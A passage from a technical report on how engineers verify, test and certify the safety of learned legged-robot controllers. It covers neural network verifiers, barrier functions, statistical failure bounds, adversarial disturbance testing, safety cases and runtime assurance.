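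Even rare errors can matter because a filter that optimises tends to select them. Among the velocities that the network rates as safe, the search in Agile But Safe picks the one that leads closest to the goal. If the network wrongly rates one fast velocity as safe, the search will pick it over every slower velocity that is safe. An error rate measured on random states can therefore understate the error rate on the commands that the filter selects.

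A learned safety test is also hardest to check on high-dimensional systems, where learning is most useful. Lin and colleagues could compare their network with exact values because their car has three dimensions, but that comparison doesn't cover the legs. There are no exact values to compare with for the 36-dimensional quadruped. Oh and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction later, which would give a probabilistic guarantee.

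On present evidence, a learned filter is worth adding to a fast-moving robot, but only a measured success rate supports its claim to safety. The theorem applies to exact values, which the network approximates, and it does not limit how large the network's errors can be. Hsu and colleagues describe one way to recover a guarantee. They treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle", and a supervisor uses a predictive model to decide whether the robot may follow the policy's advice. The network's errors then won't cause a collision as long as the supervisor's model of the robot and its surroundings is right.

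## Verifying the trained network by proof

A learned policy or filter would have a much stronger claim to safety if engineers could bound its errors at every state, including states that no simulation visited. Neural network verifiers attempt this by computing provable bounds on a trained network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. To prove something about a moving robot, engineers also need a mathematical model of the robot, and they have to analyze the network and the model together over many control steps.

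### Bounding the output

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a robot stands x metres short of a mark on the floor, with x between 0 and 1, and a tiny network decides how far it moves in the next control step:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The robot covers whatever distance remains, up to half a metre, so the true range of y is 0 to 0.5.

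The simplest verifier passes intervals through the network. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic bounds their difference between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but three times as wide as the true range, because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms contain the same x. An output of −0.5 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

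Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, keeps track of x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z can be anywhere from l (negative) to u (positive), then

sz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope s between 0 and 1. Here z = x − 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the upper line is x/2, and ReLU(x) is simply x. Hence y is at least x − x/2, which is never negative. With s = 1, y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so the linear bounds recover the exact range. With s = 0 the upper limit would have been 1, which is why the verifier adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. In larger networks linear bounds are loose too, but much less so than intervals.

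A verifier can also fail to determine whether a property holds. α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property, and returns "unknown" if time runs out. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it placed first among 13 tools. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. A counterexample very close to the limit of a property may count as valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network. A proof for a robot therefore needs a margin larger than the rounding error.

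### Following the loop through time

After one control step, the robot in the example is x − y metres from the mark. The range of this new distance becomes the input region for the next step, so any slack carries over. The table gives the possible distances according to three methods:

| Control steps | True distance | Intervals throughout | Exact range of y, subtracted as an interval | Linear bounds on network and robot together |
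|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 m | −1 to 1.5 m | −0.5 to 1 m | 0 to 0.5 m |
| 2 | 0 | −2.5 to 2.5 m | −1 to 1 m | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 to 4.5 m | −1.5 to 1 m | 0 |

The real robot reaches the mark in two steps and stays there, but the interval bounds after three steps include a position 5 metres past it. Even with a perfect analysis of the network, the bounds loosen by half a metre per step, because the subtraction is done without matching each y to its x.

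*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the controller's output at the start of each control interval and computing the robot's motion while that command stays constant. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) chains all the steps into one computation, so that linear bounds can preserve the relationship between state and command from step to step. Its tool, CLIPPER, reports the possible states at each step as a box with sides parallel to the axes. When the robot's motion rotates the true set of states, the corners of the box include states the robot can't reach, and this error builds up as well.

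### Splitting the region and training for tighter bounds

A verifier can reduce the slack by splitting the input region and bounding each piece separately. Interval arithmetic bounds y between 0 and 1 when x is split into halves, between 0 and 0.75 for quarters, and between 0 and 0.625 for eighths, so each round of splitting halves the excess. This is easy in one dimension, but halving every dimension of a quadruped's 36-dimensional state just once produces 2³⁶ boxes, about 69 billion. A graphics card can process tens of thousands at a time, and good verifiers split only the dimensions that affect the bound most. CLIPPER can also split the set of states during a run. In two benchmarks, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting region into the same number of pieces.

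Another approach is to train a network that is easier to bound. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) computes the reachable sets during training and penalises their volume. Two policies for a simple vehicle, one trained with a heavy penalty and one with a light penalty, produced almost identical behaviour, but the heavy penalty gave much tighter bounds. Another training term penalises sets that keep moving. In one run, the set at step 23 lay entirely inside the set at step 22, which proves that the vehicle can never leave the step-22 set once it is there. This extends a finite proof to all future time. Because both terms are only penalties, training can still end with a policy that fails verification.

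In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a drone controller trained against the verifier's bounds took a fifth of the time to verify. The benchmarks in *Closing the Loop* include a similar comparison between two controllers of the same size that steer the same simulated robot around an obstacle. CLIPPER took 865 seconds to certify the ordinary controller and 106 seconds to certify the one with adversarial training. CORA, a competing tool, took 265 and 7 seconds.

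A reflex policy may be harder to verify regardless of how it is trained. Suppose a robot steps left if a ball comes slightly from the right, and right if it comes slightly from the left. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input. If the robot's motion also changes continuously, there must be some path in between for which the robot doesn't move sideways and the ball hits it. A verifier would correctly reject this policy. The robot needs another way to avoid the ball, such as ducking, or an explicit switch between the two manoeuvres, which would let the verifier analyse them as separate cases.

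### The largest closed loops

Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools on 12 standard problems, using a desktop computer with one graphics card. The table gives the fastest result for seven of them:

| System | State dimensions | Hidden layers | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | A five-layer network, 20 units per layer | 50 | Certified in 0.5 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 64, 64, 64 | 30 | Certified in 2.4 s |
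| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | Certified in 13 s |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | 64, 64 | 30 | Certified in 265 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 256, 256 | 40 | No tool succeeded |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 20 | Reachable set in 15 s, but the requirement is false |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 64, 64, 64 | 50 | No tool succeeded |

The largest certified systems have six dimensions, as does the drone that Chaudhury and colleagues verified, whose network has layers of 24, 48 and 24 units. A Go2 has 36 dimensions, and a proof about dodging a ball would add at least the ball's position and velocity. REBot's avoidance policy, with layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, has 20 times as many connections between its hidden layers as the attitude controller. The proofs also cover a short horizon. Fifty steps last five seconds in cruise control, but only one second for a policy that makes 50 decisions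 a second.

Of these differences, the size of the network probably matters least. In the unicycle problem, only 7 of the 500 units could switch between zero and positive in the region CLIPPER examined on its first pass, and most of the slack came from the vehicle's equations of motion. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines this forward analysis with a backward one to try to ease the problem of dimension.

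The starting regions are small as well. The unicycle's certificate covers positions within a square 0.05 units wide and headings within 0.01 radians. To certify a dodge, an engineer would have to cover every stance, walking speed and ball path that the requirement allows. The certificates also apply to discrete-time models, so they do not cover what happens between time steps.

A policy that only commands velocities is a more realistic target for verification. If the robot is modeled as a sliding disc near one obstacle, the problem has about four dimensions, two for relative position and two for the robot's velocity, with the obstacle's velocity treated as a bounded disturbance. Current tools might handle a problem of that size. The proof would depend on a bound on how far the robot's motion deviates from the commanded velocities, as it does for a safety filter.

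### Verified barrier functions

A verifier can prove that a barrier function is valid without following the robot through time, because the barrier condition concerns a single instant. If the condition holds throughout the safe set, the theorem guarantees safety for all future time, so slack in the bounds cannot build up from step to step. But the verifier must check the whole safe set instead of a small starting region. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual practice of training the network on sampled states and then verifying it over the entire state space.

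*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks two conditions for a barrier network h. First, h must be negative at every unsafe state. Second, wherever h is zero or positive, some permitted command must satisfy ḣ ≥ −αh. Researchers often leave the second condition unchecked. It involves the gradient of h, so the method extends linear bounds to gradients and combines them with bounds on the robot's dynamics. Because the command enters this condition linearly, the best command is always at the limits of the motors, and the verifier needs to check only those limits. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the region. If it finds a violation, h is invalid, and the engineer can add the failing state to the training data.

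On an old graphics card, the method verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while a general-purpose solver timed out on the same problem. Verifying networks with two layers of 64 units took from 1.7 seconds, with 1,432 regions, to 2,147 seconds, with about 3 million. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the dynamics and the shape of the barrier, and even a small network can be slow to verify.

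The same approach can verify a policy directly. The engineer replaces the best available command in the barrier condition with the policy's command. If the condition holds throughout the safe set, the policy keeps the robot safe without a filter, at least in the model.

### What contact adds

The proofs above start from equations of motion that are mostly smooth. Vertovec and colleagues, for example, assume that the dynamics have continuous derivatives. A walking robot violates this assumption every time a foot lands, because the impact changes its velocity almost instantly.

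Each of a quadruped's four feet can be on or off the ground, which gives 16 combinations, or 81 if a foot on the ground may also slide. Within one region of starting states, some motions bring a foot down in the current control step and others a step later. The verifier must either follow these cases separately, which multiplies the computation, or enclose them all in one large set, which loosens the resulting bounds.

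Friction determines whether a foot holds or slides, and nobody knows its exact value in advance. The verifier can treat the coefficient as an unknown within a range, such as the 0.4 to 1.1 used to train the Go1's walking policy. This adds a dimension to the space the verifier must check, or several if each foot may stand on a different surface.

Verifying the policy against the simulator that trained it is difficult because a verifier needs a model built from operations it can bound. For α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues list arithmetic, trigonometric functions and common network layers, whereas physics simulators typically calculate contact forces with an iterative solver. Even a complete proof would apply only to the simulator, whose contact points and friction laws simplify the real ones. An engineer can add a disturbance to the model large enough to cover the difference, but has to estimate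 its size from measurements on the robot.

### Cameras and lidar

A verifier also needs a precise description of the possible inputs. For positions and velocities, a lower and upper bound on each is enough. For a camera, the description would have to include every possible image of a person in the corridor, in any clothes and any light, and no formula defines that set. Allowing each pixel of one photograph to vary slightly covers sensor noise but not a change of clothes.

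Researchers can replace the camera with a second network that generates images from the state. Akinwande and colleagues analyse an emergency braking system this way. The car's state has only two dimensions, its speed and its distance from a stopped obstacle, and four further variables alter the generated image. Earlier work had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of those safe, some by a calculation that ignores the controller and assumes the car never brakes. The other 2,752 remained undecided after 120 hours on a data-centre graphics card. The proofs cover only the generated images, and a real camera may produce others.

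Geometry predicts the lidar distance to a known shape, which seems to make lidar easier to handle in a proof, but real scans have gaps. In the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, raw detections missed most of a rolling ball, so a proof that assumes complete scans would not have applied. The number of inputs is also a problem, because a policy like Omni-Perception takes in ten whole scans at once.

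The practical choice is to start the proof after perception. The engineer assumes that the estimated position of every obstacle is within, say, 10 cm of the truth, proves the rest on that basis, and tests how often the assumption fails. This approach does not work for a policy that maps scans directly to joint targets, because it produces no position estimates.

### ContractionPPO and stability

In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) attempt to certify a policy for a full quadruped. The policy's layers are the same size as those of REBot's avoidance policy. The certificate is for stability, meaning that any two motions that start near each other in the simulated closed loop should converge exponentially.

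To express this, they measure the difference e between the robot's state and a reference with a weighted squared distance,

V = eᵀM(x)e,

where M is a matrix that depends on the state x. The loop is stable in their sense if V always shrinks at some rate r, so that V̇ ≤ −rV. A second network learns M alongside the policy, with a penalty wherever a simulated state violates the condition. Training uses the full state from the simulator, while the policy sees only what the robot can sense. The second network does not run on the robot.

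A theorem is supposed to extend the result from the sampled states to the whole region that training explored. It relies on limits on how sharply both networks' outputs can change as their inputs change, combined with bounds on the robot's dynamics. It assumes that the dynamics are smooth, which does not hold when a foot hits the ground, and that the robot never leaves the region. The paper gives no values for the constants in these bounds, so a reader cannot check whether the trained policy meets the theorem's condition.

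The proof also appears to contain a sign error. The rate r enters the stability condition with a plus sign, but the final bound subtracts it, which would make faster convergence easier to prove than slower convergence. The theorem requires a negative bound, but with the sign corrected the bound is a sum of positive terms, so the theorem could not certify any policy. As published, ContractionPPO is better seen as a training method with good experimental results.

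In a hardware test, a Go1 had to hold a handstand on a moving platform. It stayed within a circle of 0.8 metres radius with ContractionPPO, but left the circle with an ordinary policy and with two other learned controllers. With ContractionPPO, it also stayed inside in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which training had not included. ContractionPPO's failure rate is unclear, because the text gives an average of 10% but the table of results shows no failures in 2,500 episodes.

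None of these tests involved an obstacle, and even a valid stability certificate would not show that the robot avoids one, because the condition on V constrains how motions relate to each other and has no term for the positions of people or balls. For example, if a controller makes a robot's distance from a fixed point shrink exponentially, two robots that start in different places will converge, but both will hit anyone standing at that point.

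Stability could still supply something that a safety filter lacks. If disturbances never exceed a size d, the theory of contraction keeps the robot's eventual distance from its reference below

(2d/r)√(m_max/m_min),

where m_max and m_min are the largest and smallest weights that M can apply. A planner could then keep the reference further than this from every obstacle. For a learned walking policy, that would be a proved bound on the tracking error, which engineers currently have to estimate from trials.

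## Measuring safety by testing

When engineers can't prove that a robot is safe, they can run trials, count the failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could be. This calculation doesn't require a model of the robot, but the trials must be a fair sample of the encounters the robot will have later.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose the robot fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

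(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten trials, the bound is 26%. A robot that hits somebody in one in four encounters would still pass all ten trials about 6% of the time.

| Trials, all without a failure | The failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n. At one ball every two minutes, 2,995 trials take about 100 hours, and a single collision raises the number needed to about 4,740. An engineer who restarts the count after each collision, without changing the robot, will eventually get a run of any length without collisions, so the number of trials has to be fixed in advance. If the engineer retrains the policy after a collision, the earlier trials are not evidence about the retrained policy.

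The same calculation applies to operating time. If collisions happen at random, T hours without one put the rate below about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate below one collision per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 collision-free hours near people, or 300 hours for each robot in a fleet of 100. Published trials are much shorter. *UEREBot* lists long deployments as untested and warns that sensor drift and hardware wear may affect performance.

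### Intervals for published rates

When some trials fail, the 95% interval around a measured rate r is approximately

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n).

UEREBot avoided obstacles in 70% of 200 trials on the real Go2, so the 95% confidence interval for its true avoidance rate is about 63 to 76%. The wheeled-legged M20 had a rate of 71% in 75 trials, with an interval of about 59 to 81%. The lidar policy Omni-Perception avoided moving people in 27 of 30 trials, which gives an interval of about 73 to 98%.

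Xu and colleagues report that REBot avoided 56% of attacks, but they don't give the number of trials, so the uncertainty in that figure is unknown. If the robot avoided 14 of 25 attacks, its true avoidance rate could lie between about 35 and 75%. If it avoided 112 of 200, the range would be 49 to 63%.

Small samples also make measured rates vary between tests of the same system. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot in nine simulated crowd settings, with ten trials in each. The robot had no collisions in seven of the settings, but ten collision-free trials alone show only that the collision rate in that setting is below 26%. In another setting, with eight people walking in random directions, the collision rate was 10% in the main comparison and 20% in a later test of the full system.

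All these bounds assume that trials are independent and that future encounters come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If all 200 trials take place in one corridor, with the same floor and the same person throwing the ball, they provide good evidence about how the robot will do in that corridor, but they are closer to a single trial as evidence about other buildings.

### Bounding the error of a learned safe set

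Simulation makes millions of trials affordable. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, used them to check safe sets that a neural network had learned. They draw N random states from the learned set, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the number k that end in failure. They then look for an ε that satisfies

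Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. With confidence of at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε. For k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, the formula for trials without a failure.

The formula comes from scenario optimisation, a method for choosing a quantity, such as a safety margin, that satisfies randomly drawn constraints (scenarios). The engineer can discard k of the constraints in return for a larger ε. Lin and Bansal tried this on a nine-dimensional problem in which three cars must avoid one another. Allowing no failures in the sample, they could certify a set with a volume of 0.56 as 99.999% safe. Allowing some failures raised the volume to 0.81 and lowered the certified safe share to 99.974%. In another example,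 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states failed, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe, with 90% confidence.

A learned set can also fail the check entirely. For a rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, no part of the original set reached 99.99%. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, they certified a volume of 0.19. All these figures come from simulations without disturbances.

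The formula also produced the 0.49-metre margin in the Go1 filter of Lin and colleagues. With ten million sampled states, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹², k is about 97,800, meaning that about that many of the sampled errors exceed the margin. Without an allowance for chance in the sampling, k would have been 100,000, so the allowance makes little difference. If the filter could tolerate errors in 10% of states, a margin of 0.22 metres would be enough.

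However, if a type of scene makes up 3% of the robot's surroundings, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 100 simulated scenes will be of that type, no matter how many states the engineer samples in each. For unfamiliar scenes, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 100 than to ten million.

### Bounding the error of a predicted path

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a safety radius. For pedestrians, the engineer records N walks, compares each one with the path that the software predicted, and notes the largest distance between the two at any moment. This distance is the score s. The radius is

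q = the k-th smallest score, with k = (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

A new pedestrian then stays within q of the predicted path for the whole walk with probability at least 1 − α. This holds if the new walk is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the N + 1 walks is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, so the chance that it is among the k lowest is at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

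With 99 recorded walks and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the planner keeps an extra 0.6 metres of clearance from the predicted path. With 18 walks or fewer, k is larger than N and the method gives no finite radius. The method works with any prediction software, however inaccurate, because larger errors produce a larger radius. But a 5% error rate is high for a busy corridor. If 100 people pass the robot in a day, about five of them will leave their predicted zones.

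Lin and Bansal prove that this version of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation. Using one to confirm the other adds no assurance, because both fail if future encounters differ from the recorded ones.

### People who react to the robot

Recorded walks show how people moved around the robot given how it behaved at the time. If the engineer then adds a safety radius, the robot takes different paths and people respond differently, so the recorded errors may no longer apply. People can also change their behaviour while the robot stays the same. Visitors who gave it plenty of room in the first week may walk much closer once they are used to it.

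*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction software ignored this reaction. The target was for 90% of walks to stay inside the predicted zone. When the zone's radius was calibrated once, at about 0.54 metres, and never updated, the share fell to nearly zero. A radius of about 0.78 metres was enough to meet the target. The pedestrian reacted safely by moving away, but a curious child who walks towards a robot would violate the same assumption, that people do not react, more dangerously.

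Their remedy is to enlarge the radius before each change of policy:

new radius = q + β × (largest change in the robot's commands),

where q is the radius measured under the old policy and β limits how strongly a person's path can respond to a change in the robot's commands. They prove that the 90% target then holds with high confidence after every update, provided that the first radius was large enough and the planner can find a plan. For real people nobody knows β, and an estimate from data brings back the problem of whether the data are representative. In the car experiment, each update also used 1,000 new encounters, which is easy in simulation and laborious in a real corridor.

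Another approach is to adjust the radius continuously while the robot runs. CoCoNav, which Guo and colleagues also deployed on a real quadruped, enlarges the radius after prediction errors that exceed it and shrinks it when predictions hold. This needs no assumption about how people behave. The theorem limits the share of time steps with too little clearance to

δ + r_T + (share of steps with an undetected person or no certified plan),

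where δ is the chosen error rate and r_T is a term that shrinks with the number of steps T. It shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/log T. If the constant in its formula is 1, r_T is still 0.13 after an hour at 50 steps a second.

The guarantee also applies only to the average violation rate. A rate of 1% allows 36 seconds of violations in an hour, and all of them could involve the same person. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticizes adaptive methods of this kind for needing a long warm-up before the average is meaningful. It instead simulates how people would respond to each plan and recalculates the radius from the simulated responses, so the result depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

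The robot itself can also depart from the assumed distribution. *SafeMind* (2026) describes a quadruped controller with a probabilistic barrier condition. The paper calls its probability bound a target because foot impacts and gaps in perception can disturb the stochastic model behind the bound.

### Searching for failures

Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pushed a simulated ANYmal quadruped in four standard ways, with random forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. The robot did not fall in any of 1,000 trials. They then trained an adversarial network to choose pushes within the same limits, and those pushes toppled the robot every time.

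The two results are compatible. The formula for clean records gives a failure rate below 0.3% after 1,000 trials, but only for pushes drawn at random in those four ways. Pushes at the wrong moments in the stride are very rare in such a sample.

Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger policy, which had walked through tunnels in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. They kept the disturbances small and smooth, so that a robot might plausibly meet them in the field:

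- velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second
- errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation
- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet

No single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. A combination of commands and orientation errors also made a real ANYmal lose its balance on flat ground. With the orientation error limited to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot. However, the robot's orientation estimate was off by more than that, almost 3 degrees, during an ordinary indoor walk.

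People are much worse at finding such weaknesses. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a robot running the simpler policy, using joysticks. Three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary with similar restrictions needed 1.4 seconds.

Training against the attacks can also improve the policy. Shi and colleagues retrained the stronger policy with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. The retrained policy withstood new adversaries with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees and followed velocity commands about as accurately as before.

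Later work has extended the method to other robots and attacks. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used disturbances that made two quadrupeds, an Aliengo and an ANYmal, unstable within about 1.5 seconds. These disturbances repeated at regular intervals, possibly in time with the robot's steps. Retraining the policy against them lowered its performance at first, then gradually restored it. *Keep on Going* (2025) found that randomised physics alone does not make humanoid motion policies robust. It trains policies against an adversary that attacks only in vulnerable states, because constant attacks make the policies too cautious.

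These attacks test balance and walking. To test avoidance, an engineer could let the adversary choose when and from where to throw the ball, within the limits of the corridor requirement. Shi and colleagues cite similar earlier work on self-driving cars, in which researchers searched for pedestrian movements that cause a crash.

### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no failures, the robot may be safe or the search may have been weak. In one test, Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the walking policy's score, a common choice in this field. This adversary never toppled the robot, apparently because making it walk badly was enough to lower the score, but an adversary rewarded for falls toppled the same robot. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) rewards its adversary with the negative of the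 walking policy's reward, so surviving its attacks may be weak evidence that a robot won't fall.

A search also covers only the disturbances its designer allows. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues let the adversary push the robot sideways in one direction only, then retrained the policy until it withstood those pushes better. A new adversary that could push both ways toppled the robot again, mostly with pushes from the side that the retraining had left out.

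An adversarial search cannot try every sequence of actions, since even two choices at each of 50 steps in a second give about 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Adversarial testing is therefore better at measuring a margin, such as the smallest orientation error that causes a fall, than at showing that no failure exists. Its success rate also does not predict how often a robot will fall in ordinary use, because a robot that an adversary topples every time may otherwise fall only rarely.

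### Why rates from different papers do not form a ranking

Agile But Safe, the controller with a learned safety test, has an avoidance rate of 0.11 in REBot's paper and 0.56 in *UEREBot*. Both rates come from simulation, and the controller did not become five times better in between. The task changed:

| | REBot's paper | *UEREBot* |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot does | Stands still until an obstacle approaches | Walks to a goal over uneven ground, among fixed obstacles |
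| Moving obstacles | Aimed at the robot from all around, including above and below | Balls with random positions, speeds and directions |
| What the score covers | Reaction times of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | All episodes |
| Score of Agile But Safe | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The 0.56 happens to equal REBot's rate on the real robot, but REBot did far better when both methods faced the same attacks. The matching numbers therefore don't show that the methods are equally good.

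The mix of attacks alone can change a score considerably. In simulation, REBot's rates were 5%, 65% and 81% for short, medium and long reaction times. Its overall rate would be 70% in a test with 10% short, 20% medium and 70% long reaction times, but 37% in a test with 50% short, 40% medium and 10% long.

Some papers give no failure rate. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) shows one representative dodgeball trial each for two robots, a Go2 and a G1, and describes the results as "consistent and repeatable". These trials show that the manoeuvre is possible, but not how often it fails.

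Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, especially if every method faces the same encounters. *UEREBot* used the same random seeds for all methods, so the 0.20 gap it reports between its system and the next best is better evidence than any comparison with REBot's 56%. On real robots, such comparisons need more trials than most papers report. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a robot that avoids 70% of attacks and one that avoids 56%, an engineer would need about 180 trials of each under the same conditions.

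## Making the case to a certifier

A certifier has to decide whether a particular robot may work near people in a particular place. The manufacturer has to show how its evidence applies to the whole robot, because neither a proof that models the robot as a sliding disc nor a success rate from a laboratory is enough alone.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The usual format is a safety case, which has a claim about the robot in a stated environment, an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each. For the corridor robot, the main claim about people is passive safety, which means the robot will be at rest before anybody touches it.

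| Smaller claim | Evidence with a safety filter | Evidence with a reflex policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors find every person within 1.52 m | Tests of the sensors | Trials of the whole robot |
| The command to stop comes in time | A proof, for a robot that moves as modelled | The same trials |
| The legs carry out the command without a fall | Trials of stopping | The same trials |
| The electronics seldom fail | Failure rates of the components | Failure rates of the components |
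| People in the corridor stay below 1.5 m/s | Observation of the corridor | Observation of the corridor |

With a reflex policy alone, a single success rate has to support the first three claims, so retraining the policy invalidates the evidence for all of them. With a filter, a manufacturer who changes the lidar can repeat the sensor tests and keep the proof, as long as the new lidar adds no delay. The third row is usually the weak point of a filter's case, because few published filters have a proved bound on tracking error.

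### Failure rates per hour

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Two standards divide it into levels. IEC 61508, which applies across industries, defines safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849-1, for machinery, defines performance levels from a to e. For a function in constant or frequent use, each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. Dividing by ten encounters an hour gives a rate per encounter:

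| Safety integrity level | Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | b or c | Below 10⁻⁵ | Below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | d | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | e | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 1 in 100 million |

Under ISO 13849-1, the required performance level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid it. A robot that works among people all day and could break somebody's hip needs level d if people can usually get out of its way, and level e if they can't.

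Published avoidance rates are very far from level d:

| System on a real robot | Failed trials | Multiple of the level d limit |
|---|---|---|
| UEREBot, moving obstacles | 30% | 3 million |
| Omni-Perception, moving people | 10% | 1 million |
| PAC-MAN, thrown balls | 5% | 500,000 |

This comparison is too harsh in one respect. Experimenters aimed most of these obstacles at the robot, whereas most people in a corridor would walk past without contact whatever the robot did. If only one encounter in a thousand needs a response, the tolerable failure rate per response rises to 1 in 10,000, but a 30% failure rate would still be 3,000 times that.

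Testing the whole robot against the stricter figure is impractical. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at three divided by the number of failure-free trials, so a manufacturer would need 30 million encounters without a failure. At ten encounters an hour, that would take about 340 years of continuous operation.

These hourly rates were also meant for random hardware faults, such as a broken wire. A software error recurs every time the same situation arises. For software, the standards prescribe development methods, including written specifications, reviews and systematic tests. These methods are hard to apply to a policy like REBot's, because no line of its code corresponds to "brake for a child", so a reviewer can't check that behavior by reading the code.

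### Runtime assurance

Engineers can avoid certifying the policy if the robot stays safe whatever the policy does. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design for this purpose, called Simplex, and the general approach is now known as runtime assurance. It has three parts:

- A **complex controller**, here the learned policy, normally runs the robot. Nobody has verified it.
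- A **backup controller** is simple enough to verify. It can keep the robot safe from any state in a known set R.
- A **monitor**, also verified, decides which of the two is in charge.

At each decision the monitor checks that

Reach(x, ε) ⊆ R,

where Reach(x, ε) contains every state that the robot could get to from its present state x during one decision period ε, under any command that the policy might give. If the check succeeds, the robot will still be in R at the next decision, so the policy may continue. If it fails, the backup controller takes over while the robot is still in R. A robot that starts in R therefore stays safe, and the proof uses no property of the policy.

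The rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved for wheeled robots can serve as this type of monitor. Its 1.52-metre clearance for the corridor robot assumes that the policy commands maximum acceleration until the next decision, so the robot can still brake in time in that worst case.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes between this arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI inside a safety function. Agile But Safe resembles Simplex in having an agile policy, a safety test and a backup policy. But the test and backup are also neural networks, so a certifier would need evidence for both.

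The corridor requirement has two parts, dodging and stopping, which Simplex can treat separately. Dodging a ball mostly protects the robot, so a learned reflex could do it outside the safety function, as long as the monitor could still veto a dodge that would carry the robot into a person. But if the ball could knock the robot over onto somebody, dodging would also protect people, and it would need evidence as good as that for stopping.

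### What the monitor and the backup need

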